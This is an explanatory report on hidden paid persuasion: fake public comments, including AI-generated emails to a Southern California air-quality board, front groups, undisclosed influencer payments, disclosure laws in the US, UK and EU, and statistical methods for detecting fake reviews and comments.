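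People complained about fake comments before the FCC voted, but establishing who was responsible took much longer. BuzzFeed News reporters investigated the comments in 2019, two years before the attorney general published her findings, according to the outlet's *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. Three lead generators then agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The attorney general criticised the broadband companies but concluded that they had not broken New York law. Many people expected the FCC to try to restore the rules, but only because a new appointment would give Democrats a majority.

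The fake comments probably didn't change any commissioner's mind. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million others on the opposite side, so the commissioners could learn almost nothing about public opinion from the raw count. But comments can be useful to an official who doesn't believe them. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker studied the consultants who run such campaigns for companies. He told the political scientist Henry Farrell in an interview that astroturfing sometimes works because it gives policymakers "plausible deniability". Policymakers can do what an industry wants while appearing to listen to their constituents. A campaign that works this way only has to look convincing to outsiders until the vote.

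In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates the air for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The vote was close enough that a few changed minds could have mattered. More than 20,000 emails had urged the board to reject the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, to generate the emails.

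Klink partly exposed the campaign himself in August 2025, when he said in a sponsored trade magazine article that the emails had made "a massive difference in turning the tide". Los Angeles Times reporters obtained the agency's records and published their investigation in February 2026. Government Technology reprinted their article as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Klink did not answer the reporters' questions about who had paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules, but that doesn't prove that the gas company paid for the emails.

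The evidence of forgery is worrying but thin. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments, and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent the comments, and three knew nothing about them, so the number of the 172 who never wrote could be anything from 3 to 170. Staff also noticed that several messages that appeared to be from different people had come from the same CiviClick address. One email thanked the agency's executive director for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted.

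CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirms that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. He had earlier said that the campaign contacted more than half a million people, in which case only about 4% of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 messages. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts his denial, and Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency did not reach a firm conclusion. Whether residents consented matters more than whether AI was used. An AI-drafted email is still a resident's comment if she approved it, but an email she never saw is a forgery even if a person wrote it.

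Nobody has shown that the emails changed the result. Sources inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but the agency's spokeswoman would not say whether they had. The consultants who sell such campaigns and the campaigners who lost the vote are the most eager to credit the emails, and both have reasons to exaggerate. The rules would have passed only if at least two of the seven opponents had changed sides, and those seven had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and an appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's gas ban. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost.

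After the vote, the board sent the rules back to a committee. Campaigners asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to find out who paid for the campaign and whose names it had used without consent (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, 2026). State lawmakers joined them the following month (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). When Takemura's article appeared, no formal investigation had begun and the agency had no timetable for returning to the rules.

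The scandal may also hurt honest opponents of the rules. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments agencies receive, "the less credible all comments in general will become". He also expects that the safeguards agencies add in response will discourage people from commenting. The two people who confirmed their emails had every right to be heard, but officials now have reason to distrust the batch that includes their messages.

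### Exposed while the campaign was running

Walmart's front group, Working Families for Wal-Mart, survived exposure in a different form. The public relations firm Edelman created it in 2005 to counter criticism from two groups founded by trade unions. According to Walker, Walmart was the group's only funder, and the group misled people about this. SourceWatch's *Working Families for Wal-Mart* records that a Walmart spokesperson told the Associated Press the company "partly funded" the group. This statement admitted the connection while implying that the group had other backers.

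The worst embarrassment came in 2006, over the travel blog that Andreu Perez later used in her experiment. The couple who wrote it slept in Walmart's car parks, and the front group had paid for their trip. Farsetta's *Front Group's Fake Blog Just One of Wal-Mart's Recent Woes* reports that Edelman's chief executive apologised for his firm's failure to disclose this properly. Walmart later removed Edelman from the project and took the group in-house. PR Watch's *Wal-Mart Gives up Pretense of Independent Group* quotes a company spokesman saying it "no longer need[ed] a separate entity". The new website was to carry praise from employees and customers under Walmart's own name.

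So exposure probably helped end the disguise, but Walmart kept campaigning. It is impossible to say whether Walmart lost anything more, because the group was trying to improve the company's general reputation rather than win a vote.

*Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) describes a complaint about a campaign before a vote in Knoxville. In July 2026 Ashley Smith, a mother of four, got a text message from Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group she had never heard of. It asked her to speak up for Flock, a company whose cameras read car number plates for the police, and offered AI help with writing to officials. Smith noticed that it would supply the text only if she said she supported the cameras. She instead wrote her own email denouncing the campaign and sent it to her elected officials and a local blog.

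The campaign was a "partnership" between the group and Flock. On its website, the group says it designed and managed the campaign independently, while Flock contributed experience with public safety technology. Neither responded to Sledge's requests for comment. Craig Aaron of Free Press, an advocacy group critical of Flock, calls the campaign astroturf and says "there are no neighbors and there are no communities". He may be right, but a partnership doesn't have to involve payment or control, so it is still unproven that the group is a front for Flock.

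The sequence of votes suggests, but does not prove, that the exposure led to the cameras' removal. On 27 July the county commission rejected an immediate ban on the cameras and continued the debate, as reported in WIVK's *Knox County Commission Votes to Continue Flock Camera Debate, Rejects Immediate Ban* (2026). On 31 August it voted unanimously to remove them.

But a lot else happened in those five weeks. Commissioners asked why the sheriff's office had bought cameras in amounts too small to trigger a review, and the county mayor challenged the validity of the contract. The local radio station WIVK covered both disputes (*Knox Commissioners Question Flock Camera Purchases Made Below Review Threshold*, 2026; *Mayor Glenn Jacobs Challenges Validity of Knox County's Flock Camera Contract*, 2026). Cities across the country were cancelling their contracts over privacy. About 100 people packed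 the meeting (Sieber, *Knox County joins cities nationwide in removing Flock cameras*, 2026), and the commissioners mostly discussed whether the sheriff's office had an active agreement with Flock. Sledge's article, which brought the partnership to national attention, came out 17 days after the vote.

Smith's complaint may still have had some effect, because the sponsor's honesty was relevant to the decision itself. She argued that a company that "manufactures fake neighbors" would not respect the county's data rules either. Students in Pfau's experiment could think badly of a front group and still agree with it about wetlands or drug prices. Those opinions are harder to separate when the decision is whether to trust the sponsor with a record of everybody's movements.

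### Likely payments and unknown payers

Some exposures show that a campaign was probably paid for, but not who paid. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by an investigative site on 16 November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money for over a year to link to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including some that defended selling Nvidia's AI chips to China. The campaigns seemed to go through Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers according to how many people click on their links or sign up for something. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

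| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The posts belonged to Urban Legend's campaigns | The links passed through a tracking address that only this firm appears to use, and many carried the tag "urban_legend" | Strong |
| The influencers earned money from them | The firm's terms from 2023 promise fees for clicks and sign-ups, and one influencer with over 100 such links publicly recruited others to the firm | Fairly strong overall, weaker for any one post |
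| Sponsors also paid for some of the articles | One site had filed four of its five articles as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus" | Strong for those four, weaker for articles on other sites |
| Nvidia paid | Several campaigns promoted its interests | Weak |

Urban Legend declined to comment, and the sites that ran the articles did not respond. One post disclosed that it was an ad and mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so the group is a likely sponsor of one campaign, but not of the others. Urban Legend has many clients, some with conflicting aims, and three of the articles urged caution about AI. Nvidia benefits from chip sales to China, but so do its investors, and people who want to please the Trump administration might also pay for praise of its policy.

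The exposure came too late to affect at least some of the issues these campaigns addressed. One article praised a decision on chip sales that Trump had already made. The most recent campaign had ended six days before the investigation came out.

Audiences can also remain unaware of payments that are listed in a public database. In 2026 the Republican leader in the US Senate, John Thune, blamed a "paid influencer ecosystem" for online pressure to pass a voter registration bill. ALX, an influencer with more than a million followers on X, angrily insisted that support for the bill was organic. Shaw (2026), in *One of Elon Musk's Loudest Online Boosters*, found that Musk's political committee, which was pushing for the same bill, had paid ALX $170,000 during that election cycle for "social media consulting".

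The committee began making the payments in October 2024 and reported them to the Federal Election Commission, but Shaw's article did not appear until September 2026. ALX did not answer when Shaw asked whether the work included posts on his own account, so he may not have been paid to promote the bill. His followers had no practical way to consider whether he had been until a reporter looked up the records.

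### When the spending is public

If concealment were the main problem, sponsors who spend openly should face less backlash. The AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterm elections is a partial test. Most of it went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president and the company's investors funded one network, Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money went towards elections.

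*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million (42%) went on supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. Then they pulled back. By late October, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and the larger network was spending modestly, mostly in safe seats. Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger about AI and suggests that the New York primary may have forced the industry to become less visible.

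The retreat doesn't prove that voters punish candidates for accepting open support from an industry. Voters may dislike big donors in general, or they may dislike AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, blames the dislike of AI. He says the companies underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout" and AI systems that threaten jobs.

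The cryptocurrency industry's experience fits his explanation. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, and the AI networks copied its approach, so they probably did not think that open spending by an industry always backfires. But crypto may have mattered less to voters. A better test would show voters the same advertisement and tell some that an AI company had paid for it, others that a bank had, and the rest nothing about who paid.

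There is also a more ordinary explanation for the retreat. In a safe seat, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, so a group that wants friends in both parties has good reason to spend most of its money on those primaries. It has less reason to spend on contested general elections, where it would risk making an enemy of the winner.

An unpopular industry can also win. Walker (2012) points out in *Grass-Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* that tobacco-related groups spent almost $47 million in 2012 to defeat a California ballot measure that would have raised cigarette taxes to fund cancer research. He adds that pro-tobacco campaigns often fail.

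### Late exposures and campaigns nobody has found

A sponsor that wants to win a vote has to keep its secret only until the vote, while investigators have to obtain records, trace payments and find people who will talk. In Southern California, that work took the Los Angeles Times until about eight months after the vote. In the net neutrality case, it took the press about two years and the attorney general more than three. Officials rarely redo a vote on the grounds that some of the comments were fake, especially if they can give other reasons for their decision.

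Late exposure could still discourage the next campaign, but only if it harms the sponsor. In the net neutrality case, the contractors paid the penalties and the industry kept the repeal. Exposure is more likely to deter Walmart, because a retailer still depends on its reputation after a campaign ends, unlike a group set up for a single vote.

Walker is more optimistic about exposure than these cases suggest. He told Farrell that watchdogs and opponents "very often" expose astroturfing and leave the campaign worse off than when it began. Walker (2014) says much the same in discussing a campaign by Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax. He therefore advises consultants to find supporters who already have their own interest in a cause, and to be open about the client and the funding. His research drew on interviews, surveys and public records, so his knowledge of the industry goes well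 beyond the scandals. But he can't count the campaigns that nobody discovered, so it is hard to know what share are exposed.

This gap in the evidence can make exposure look powerful even if it does nothing. Suppose sponsors run 100 hidden campaigns. Fifty face well-organised opponents and win 20% of the time, while the other 50 face little opposition and win 80% of the time. Organised opponents are good at uncovering hidden campaigns, so they expose 25 of their 50 before the decision, while only 5 of the others are exposed. Exposure changes none of the results. The exposed campaigns still win only 9 times out of 30 (30%), while those that stay hidden win 41 times out of 70 (59%). Knoxville could easily be such a case, since the opponents who noticed the campaign were already numerous enough to fill the room.

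The bias can also run the other way. Reporters have more reason to investigate a surprising victory than a failed campaign, and a consultant is more likely to boast about a win, as Klink did. The best-known cases will then be ones the sponsor had already won, and exposure will look less effective than it is. A campaign that collapses because a councillor calls a constituent and finds that she never wrote to him may not make the news. Two county commissioners in North Carolina made a similar discovery when they replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, sent through CiviClick, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them.

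Companies' continued use of these consultants doesn't show whether exposure defeats campaigns either. Nearly 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, appear on the client lists that Walker studied. But much of the consultants' work is open and involves real supporters, and some companies may pay for it only because their rivals do. Agencies could provide better evidence by routinely contacting a random sample of commenters before each vote. They would find both failed and successful campaigns while the decision was still open.

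## What does the law require payers to disclose?

Disclosure law is much stricter about selling than about politics. A company that pays someone to praise its vacuum cleaner usually has to make sure the audience knows, but it often doesn't have to tell anyone when it pays a consultant to fill officials' inboxes with letters against a regulation. Many people ignore even the stricter rules on selling.

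| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Endorsement Guides | Sponsors, endorsers and agencies | A connection that could affect credibility and that the audience doesn't expect | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking it |
| US rule on reviews | Businesses that write, buy or sell reviews | Fake reviews, or payment for a favourable one | $53,088 per violation |
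| UK consumer law | Businesses, agencies and review sites | Fake reviews or concealed payment | 10% of global turnover |
| EU consumer law | Businesses | Fake reviews or concealed payment | At least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, in joint cross-border cases |
| US campaign-finance law | Candidates' committees and other political groups | Raising and spending money on elections | Roughly the sum involved, or double if deliberate |
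| US foreign-agent law | People working for a foreign sponsor | Political or publicity work | Five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| EU regulation on political advertising | Sponsors, agencies and publishers | Paid political advertising | 6% of annual income or turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI developers and organisations using their systems | Chatbots, deepfakes and some AI-written text | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |

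### Payments behind endorsements

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), an endorser's connection to a seller must be disclosed if it might affect how much weight people give the endorsement and the audience wouldn't reasonably expect it. Such a "material connection" can be money, a free product, a family tie or the chance to appear on television.

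The legal test resembles the probabilistic argument for discounting. If the audience already assumes a payment, disclosing it changes nothing. A film star who praises a food in a television commercial therefore doesn't have to disclose the payment, even if it is $1 million. A tennis player who praises an eye clinic in a talk-show interview does have to disclose that the clinic pays her, because viewers may not realise it. The duty applies even if only a "significant minority" of viewers are unaware of the payment. Advertisers don't have to reveal the size of a fee, but they do have to reveal a kind of payment that viewers wouldn't expect. Viewers expect a doctor in a television advertisement for a snoring remedy to receive a fee, but probably not a share of the sales, so the advertisement has to mention the share.

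The disclosure must be "difficult to miss". A note on an influencer's profile page or behind a link marked "more" fails this test. A platform's own label can also fail if it is small and pale and the post disappears after five seconds. The Facebook badge that 59% of Boerman's participants didn't recognise might not pass either. A notice in a talk show's closing credits comes too late, although participants in experiments discounted content most when the label came after it.

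Advertisers, endorsers and the agencies between them can all be liable. But the Guides are only the FTC's interpretation of a general ban on deceptive practices, so the FTC must still show that a particular post was deceptive. Private lawyers also bring cases. A proposed class action from June 2026 accuses the clothing company Gymshark of paying an "army" of influencers who hid their deals, according to Law360's *Gymshark's Paid Influencer 'Army' Hides Ad Deals, Says Suit*.

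### Fake and paid reviews

The US has a stricter rule for reviews, the Consumer Reviews Rule, which took effect in October 2024 and allows fines for a first offence. It bars businesses from writing or selling reviews that invent a reviewer or misrepresent a real reviewer's experience, and from buying reviews that they knew or should have known were false. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) includes the rule's full text.

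The rule also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, even if the reviews are labelled as paid. A seller may still offer customers $30 to review a free product, provided they are allowed to criticise it and the review mentions the incentive.

The rule doesn't mention AI, but it still covers AI-generated reviews. NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) gives them as an example of reviews by someone who doesn't exist. A real customer who uses a chatbot to edit her honest opinion has presumably done nothing wrong. The software's maker may not be liable either. According to DLA Piper (2025), an FTC order in December 2025 found that an AI company was not responsible for fake reviews, despite an earlier settlement.

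The FTC applied the rule in April 2026 to TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website and that customers had received free or discounted products for writing others. It also alleged that bots with fake profiles had posted software-generated comments on TruHeight's Facebook and Instagram pages.

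If 2,000 fake reviews each counted as a violation, the maximum fine would be about $106 million. TruHeight and its owners agreed to a $4 million judgment but have to pay only $750,000 because they couldn't afford the rest. The FTC's *TruHeight; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2026) treats this money as compensation for customers, not as a fine, and much of the conduct may have come before the rule took effect. Even so, the $750,000 is probably a better guide than the theoretical maximum for a seller deciding whether to buy reviews.

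Cases are also rare. DLA Piper notes that by the end of 2025, the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule in one case and sent ten warning letters. A month after the TruHeight case, the Justice Department sought civil penalties from Premium Home Service, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*.

In the UK, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* bans fake reviews and reviews that conceal an incentive. Its definition of writing a review includes "creating by any means", which covers AI. Review sites must also take reasonable steps to keep such reviews out and remove any that get through. The Act also bans traders from posing as consumers and from promoting products in editorial content without making the payment clear. The American rule exempts businesses that merely host reviews, so keeping fake reviews off their sites depends more on the platforms' own weak incentives.

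The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can enforce these bans without going to court. In March 2026 it opened five cases about reviews, described in its *Fake and misleading reviews*. It is investigating whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews, and whether Pasta Evangelists gave customers undisclosed discounts for five-star ones. It had reached no conclusions when it announced the cases. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports fines of more than £11.8 million between April and mid-October 2026, but that total covers every kind of consumer case.

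The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned fake reviews since May 2022. Businesses may not commission them, or claim that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. The directive also bans businesses from paying for promotion in editorial content without disclosing the payment. National authorities enforce the directive, so how strict it is in practice depends on the country.

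### Paying for political support

The FTC's definition of a "product" includes a company or a whole industry, but not a candidate or a law. Consumer law therefore applied when the "so-cal girlypop" promoted facial cleansing bars, but only election law applied when she promoted Tom Steyer.

American campaign-finance law relies heavily on reports to a regulator, which most of the audience will never read. Candidates' committees and super PACs must report their larger donors and their spending to the Federal Election Commission. Their formal advertisements must name who paid, but federal rules don't clearly require an influencer to label a post that a campaign bought. California does require this in state races. Elon Musk's committee did what federal law requires by reporting its payments to ALX.

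Non-profits leave a larger gap. Suppose a company gives $5 million to a non-profit without earmarking it for elections, and the non-profit then gives $5 million to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the non-profit as its donor, and the company's name doesn't have to appear anywhere. Groups that spend on elections without disclosing their sources are commonly called "dark money" groups. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules, counts more than $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms.

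A serious argument for letting donors stay anonymous is that it protects them from retaliation. In 1958 the US Supreme Court allowed the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to withhold its members' names from the state of Alabama, because members whose names became public had faced threats and lost jobs. But the same secrecy also hides the company behind a front group with one corporate donor. Requiring groups to name only their very large donors would probably expose most front groups while keeping most members of genuine groups anonymous, though it would also expose the rare rich backer of an unpopular cause.

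The rules are looser still for sponsors who pay to get the public to lobby. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act covers people paid to contact officials directly. A firm that only persuades members of the public to write to officials doesn't have to register, so an industry could generate 1.6 million pieces of mail today, as the insurers did, without anyone registering for that work. Some states require reports on such campaigns. Congress considered a federal requirement in 2007, but the Senate voted to remove it.

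Foreign sponsors face tougher rules. A 1938 law generally requires people who do political or publicity work in the US for a foreign government or other foreign sponsor to register with the Justice Department, report what they receive and label their material. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American influencers. The best-known of them said they hadn't known where the money came from. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, so a similar case might now go unpunished.

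The EU requires sponsors to tell the audience more. Since October 2025, a paid political advertisement there has had to name its sponsor and link to a notice that gives the amount spent. The rule covers campaigns about legislation as well as elections, so it applies to some of the lobbying that American law doesn't cover. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU. Sponsors may now turn to influencers, whose posts are harder to check for missing labels.

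### Comments in other people's names

Submitting a made-up comment to a US federal agency can be a crime under the general ban on false statements to the government. But a genuine commenter doesn't normally have to tell the agency that a sponsor organised and paid for the campaign behind the comment.

California passed SB 1159 after the emails against clean-air rules in Southern California. The bill's author cited the reported 20,000 AI-generated comments (California Legislature, 2026). The bill passed its final votes 74–0 and 37–0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. It will probably take effect in January 2027, like most California laws signed this year.

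The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency. It also specifies that AI systems don't count as members of the public under the state's main laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. People may still use AI to write to an agency themselves, as long as the volume and frequency are roughly what one would expect from a person.

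The ban applies only if the sender used AI, regardless of whether the named resident agreed. If CiviClick's chief executive is right that the clean-air campaign didn't use AI, the ban would not have covered it, even for emails sent in the names of people who had never seen them. The section that contains the ban sets no penalty of its own. It also doesn't require a sponsor to identify itself, so a company could pay for 20,000 emails, get every sender's consent and remain anonymous.

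### "Made by AI" and "paid for by"

California already had a law that forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote in an election, according to an analysis from the California Assembly. The law therefore doesn't cover a bot that lobbies an air-quality board.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader. Developers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Organisations that publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) must disclose that the content is artificial. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.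 The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, without delaying the other duties.

None of these rules about AI requires anyone to name a sponsor. A message may be paid for or unpaid, whether a machine or a person produced it.

| Example | Made by AI? | Sponsor behind it? |
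|---|---|---|
| Shaka Smith's advertisement for Steyer | No | Yes |
| A resident's own comment, drafted with a chatbot | Yes | No |
| The bot comments on TruHeight's pages | Yes | Yes |
| A neighbour's unprompted praise | No | No |

An AI label shows how somebody made a message, and sometimes that no human being holds the opinion in it. A payment label shows why the reader is seeing the message. A reader who treats an AI label as a sign of payment will unfairly discount the resident's comment, and Smith's advertisement could mislead her if she assumes that any message without an AI label is independent.

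To be fully useful, a payment label also has to name the sponsor, because readers can't tell from the word "ad" alone whether ten posts have the same sponsor or different ones.

### When only some people obey

Most influencers don't seem to follow the rules consistently. In *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler analysed more than 100 million Twitter posts about brands. They estimated that 96% of the sponsored posts didn't disclose the payment, and that this share fell only slightly over time even as enforcement got stricter. The estimate depends on how well their method identifies undisclosed advertisements. The European Commission and national authorities checked 576 influencers and reported in February 2024 that 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% consistently disclosed it.

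The Twitter figure counts posts, while the Commission's counts influencers. An influencer who labels nine out of ten paid posts would fail the Commission's test but add mostly labelled posts to the Twitter count.

Businesses seem to respond when a regulator contacts them directly. The CMA checked more than 100 publishers of reviews and sent advisory letters to 54 of them, and 90% made changes. But it would be harder to contact every influencer who has received a free product.

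A disclosure rule that few people obey can make unlabelled posts look more trustworthy than they are. In the earlier example, half of all endorsers take money and praise everything. The table shows how much a reader should believe unlabelled praise in that case, depending on how many of the paid endorsers label their posts.

| Paid endorsers who label their posts | Paid share of the remaining endorsers | Probability that the product is good, after unlabelled praise |
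|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 50% | 33% | 65% |
| 90% | 9% | 75% |
| All | 0% | 80% |

A reader who assumes that everyone obeys the rule will put the probability at 80%. If only 4% of paid posts carry a label, as the Twitter estimate implies, the correct figure is barely above 60%. She would have been better off without the rule, because she would have allowed for hidden payments. Her mistake is understandable, since she regularly sees labelled posts and can't count the paid posts that lack a label.

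There is some evidence that people make this kind of mistake. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on only some false news headlines, and readers became slightly more likely to believe the rest. A fact-checker's warning differs from a payment label, though, and regularly seeing payment labels might instead make people suspicious of everything.

Better compliance also increases what the few remaining violators gain by hiding their payments, even if readers estimate the compliance rate correctly. When nobody labels paid posts, secretly paid praise raises readers' estimate of the probability that the product is good from 50% to 60%. When 90% of paid endorsers use labels, the same praise raises it to 75%, because readers have good reason to trust unlabelled posts more. The penalties or the chance of getting caught would therefore have to rise to deter sponsors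 from hiding payments.

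## How is hidden payment detected?

Investigators usually detect hidden payment indirectly, through signs that tend to accompany it, such as invented reviews, reviewers who repeatedly review the same products, accounts that coordinate their posts, or comments submitted under the names of people who didn't write them. Language models have made the wording of a single message a poor clue, so researchers now mostly look for patterns across many messages. These patterns can reveal a campaign, but showing who paid for it takes other evidence.

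### Judging a message by its wording

Early researchers hoped to recognise fake reviews from their text alone. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) describes a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. It was nearly 90% accurate when tested on made-up reviews written to sound authentic. The made-up reviews also had something in common with imaginative writing.

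The reviews that sellers actually buy are harder to recognise. Their writers often own the product, and they get their refund for a review realistic enough to pass Amazon's filters. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds of evidence on products whose sellers the researchers had watched recruiting reviewers on Facebook. A classifier that used only the wording of a product's reviews missed 44% of the products with bought reviews. Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), a study for the UK government, used data from the same project and left the reviews' wording and tone out of its model because adding them did not improve the predictions.

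Fluent generated text has weakened this method further. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor language models could tell generated product reviews from real ones. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked 250 people whether tweets came from a person or an AI. When the AI had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on real tweets, people were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

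Software had the same difficulty. The best classifier was up to 99% accurate on text from ordinary models, which has obvious signs such as far more emojis than people use. Its accuracy dropped sharply on text from fine-tuned models, even though the researchers had trained it on examples from those models. Without such examples, which a platform usually wouldn't have, the fine-tuned text was particularly hard to detect.

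Even a perfect detector of AI text would not detect payment, just as an AI label doesn't show whether anyone paid for a message.

### Why an accurate detector flags so many real people

Suppose an agency receives one million comments, of which 5% are fake. It uses a detector that catches 90% of fake comments and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. The detector flags 45,000 of the 50,000 fakes, but it also flags 19,000 of the 950,000 genuine comments. About 30% of the flagged comments are therefore genuine.

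The detector's overall accuracy hides this problem. It classifies 97.6% of the comments correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 95%. The share of flagged comments that are genuine also depends heavily on how common fakes are.

| Share of the million comments that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine comments flagged | Genuine share of flagged comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
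| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| 20% | 180,000 | 16,000 | 8% |
| 80% | 720,000 | 4,000 | 0.6% |

The net neutrality comments, of which about four in five were fake, resemble the last row. An agency can't assume that its own comments include as many fakes. If only 1% are fake and it deletes everything the detector flags, most of the comments it deletes will be from real people. Contacting the people whose comments were flagged would do much less harm.

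### Asking the supposed author

Contacting the person named on a message settles whether they agreed to send it, however well the message is written. The main difficulty is that most people don't reply. The air-quality agency in Southern California heard back from only five of the 172 people it contacted.

Suppose an agency emails 200 randomly chosen commenters to ask whether they wrote their comments, 100 reply, and 10 of those say they didn't. The share of fake comments could be anywhere from 5%, if everyone who didn't reply is genuine, to 55%, if none of them is. The agency can't assume that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did, because invented people never answer email. It also can't assume that they are all fake, because busy people don't always answer. Phone calls or letters to some of them would narrow the range.

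The sample also has to be random. An agency that contacts only the people named on suspicious comments may find some forgeries, but it won't learn how common they are, so it won't know which row of the table applies.

### Reviewers who keep turning up together

Paid reviews leave a pattern that is visible only when comparing reviewers across products. Sellers recruit paid reviewers from a limited pool, so the same people review many of the products with paid reviews. Suppose two sellers each buy 50 reviews for a product from the same pool of 5,000 recruits. The two products will share 0.5 reviewers on average. Two products with 50 unpaid reviews each, from a population of a million shoppers, will share 0.0025 on average.

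He and colleagues built a network that links two products if the same person reviewed both. For each product they calculated, among other things, how many of its neighbours were linked to each other and whether it was linked to products with many links. The table shows how well a classifier did with each kind of information on products that weren't in its training data.

| Information used | Products classified correctly | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
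|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 82% | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 81% | 75% | 14% |
| Wording of the reviews | 77% | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 60% | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 86% | 83% | 12% |

Shared reviewers were the best single clue by a small margin, and wording led to the fewest false accusations. The better reason to use the reviewer network is that sellers can't easily change it, because they would have to find thousands of new recruits, while rewriting a review takes a minute. Some of the "wrongly flagged" products may also have had paid reviews, since the comparison group consisted of competitors that the researchers simply hadn't seen buying any.

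The base-rate problem applies here too. If one product in ten has bought reviews, a platform using all the information would correctly flag about 83 products in every thousand and wrongly flag about 107. He et al. therefore suggest lowering suspected products in search results instead of banning their sellers. Bans would also tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their rivals to get them banned.

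A platform may not have a list of known cheats to learn from. To test whether it could detect bought reviews without one, the researchers had an algorithm sort about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups, without telling it which had bought reviews. Two groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the suspected review buyers. This is limited evidence that the method works, because the researchers' own classifier had picked out the suspects. Both the classifier and the grouping relied heavily on shared reviewers, so they were likely to agree.

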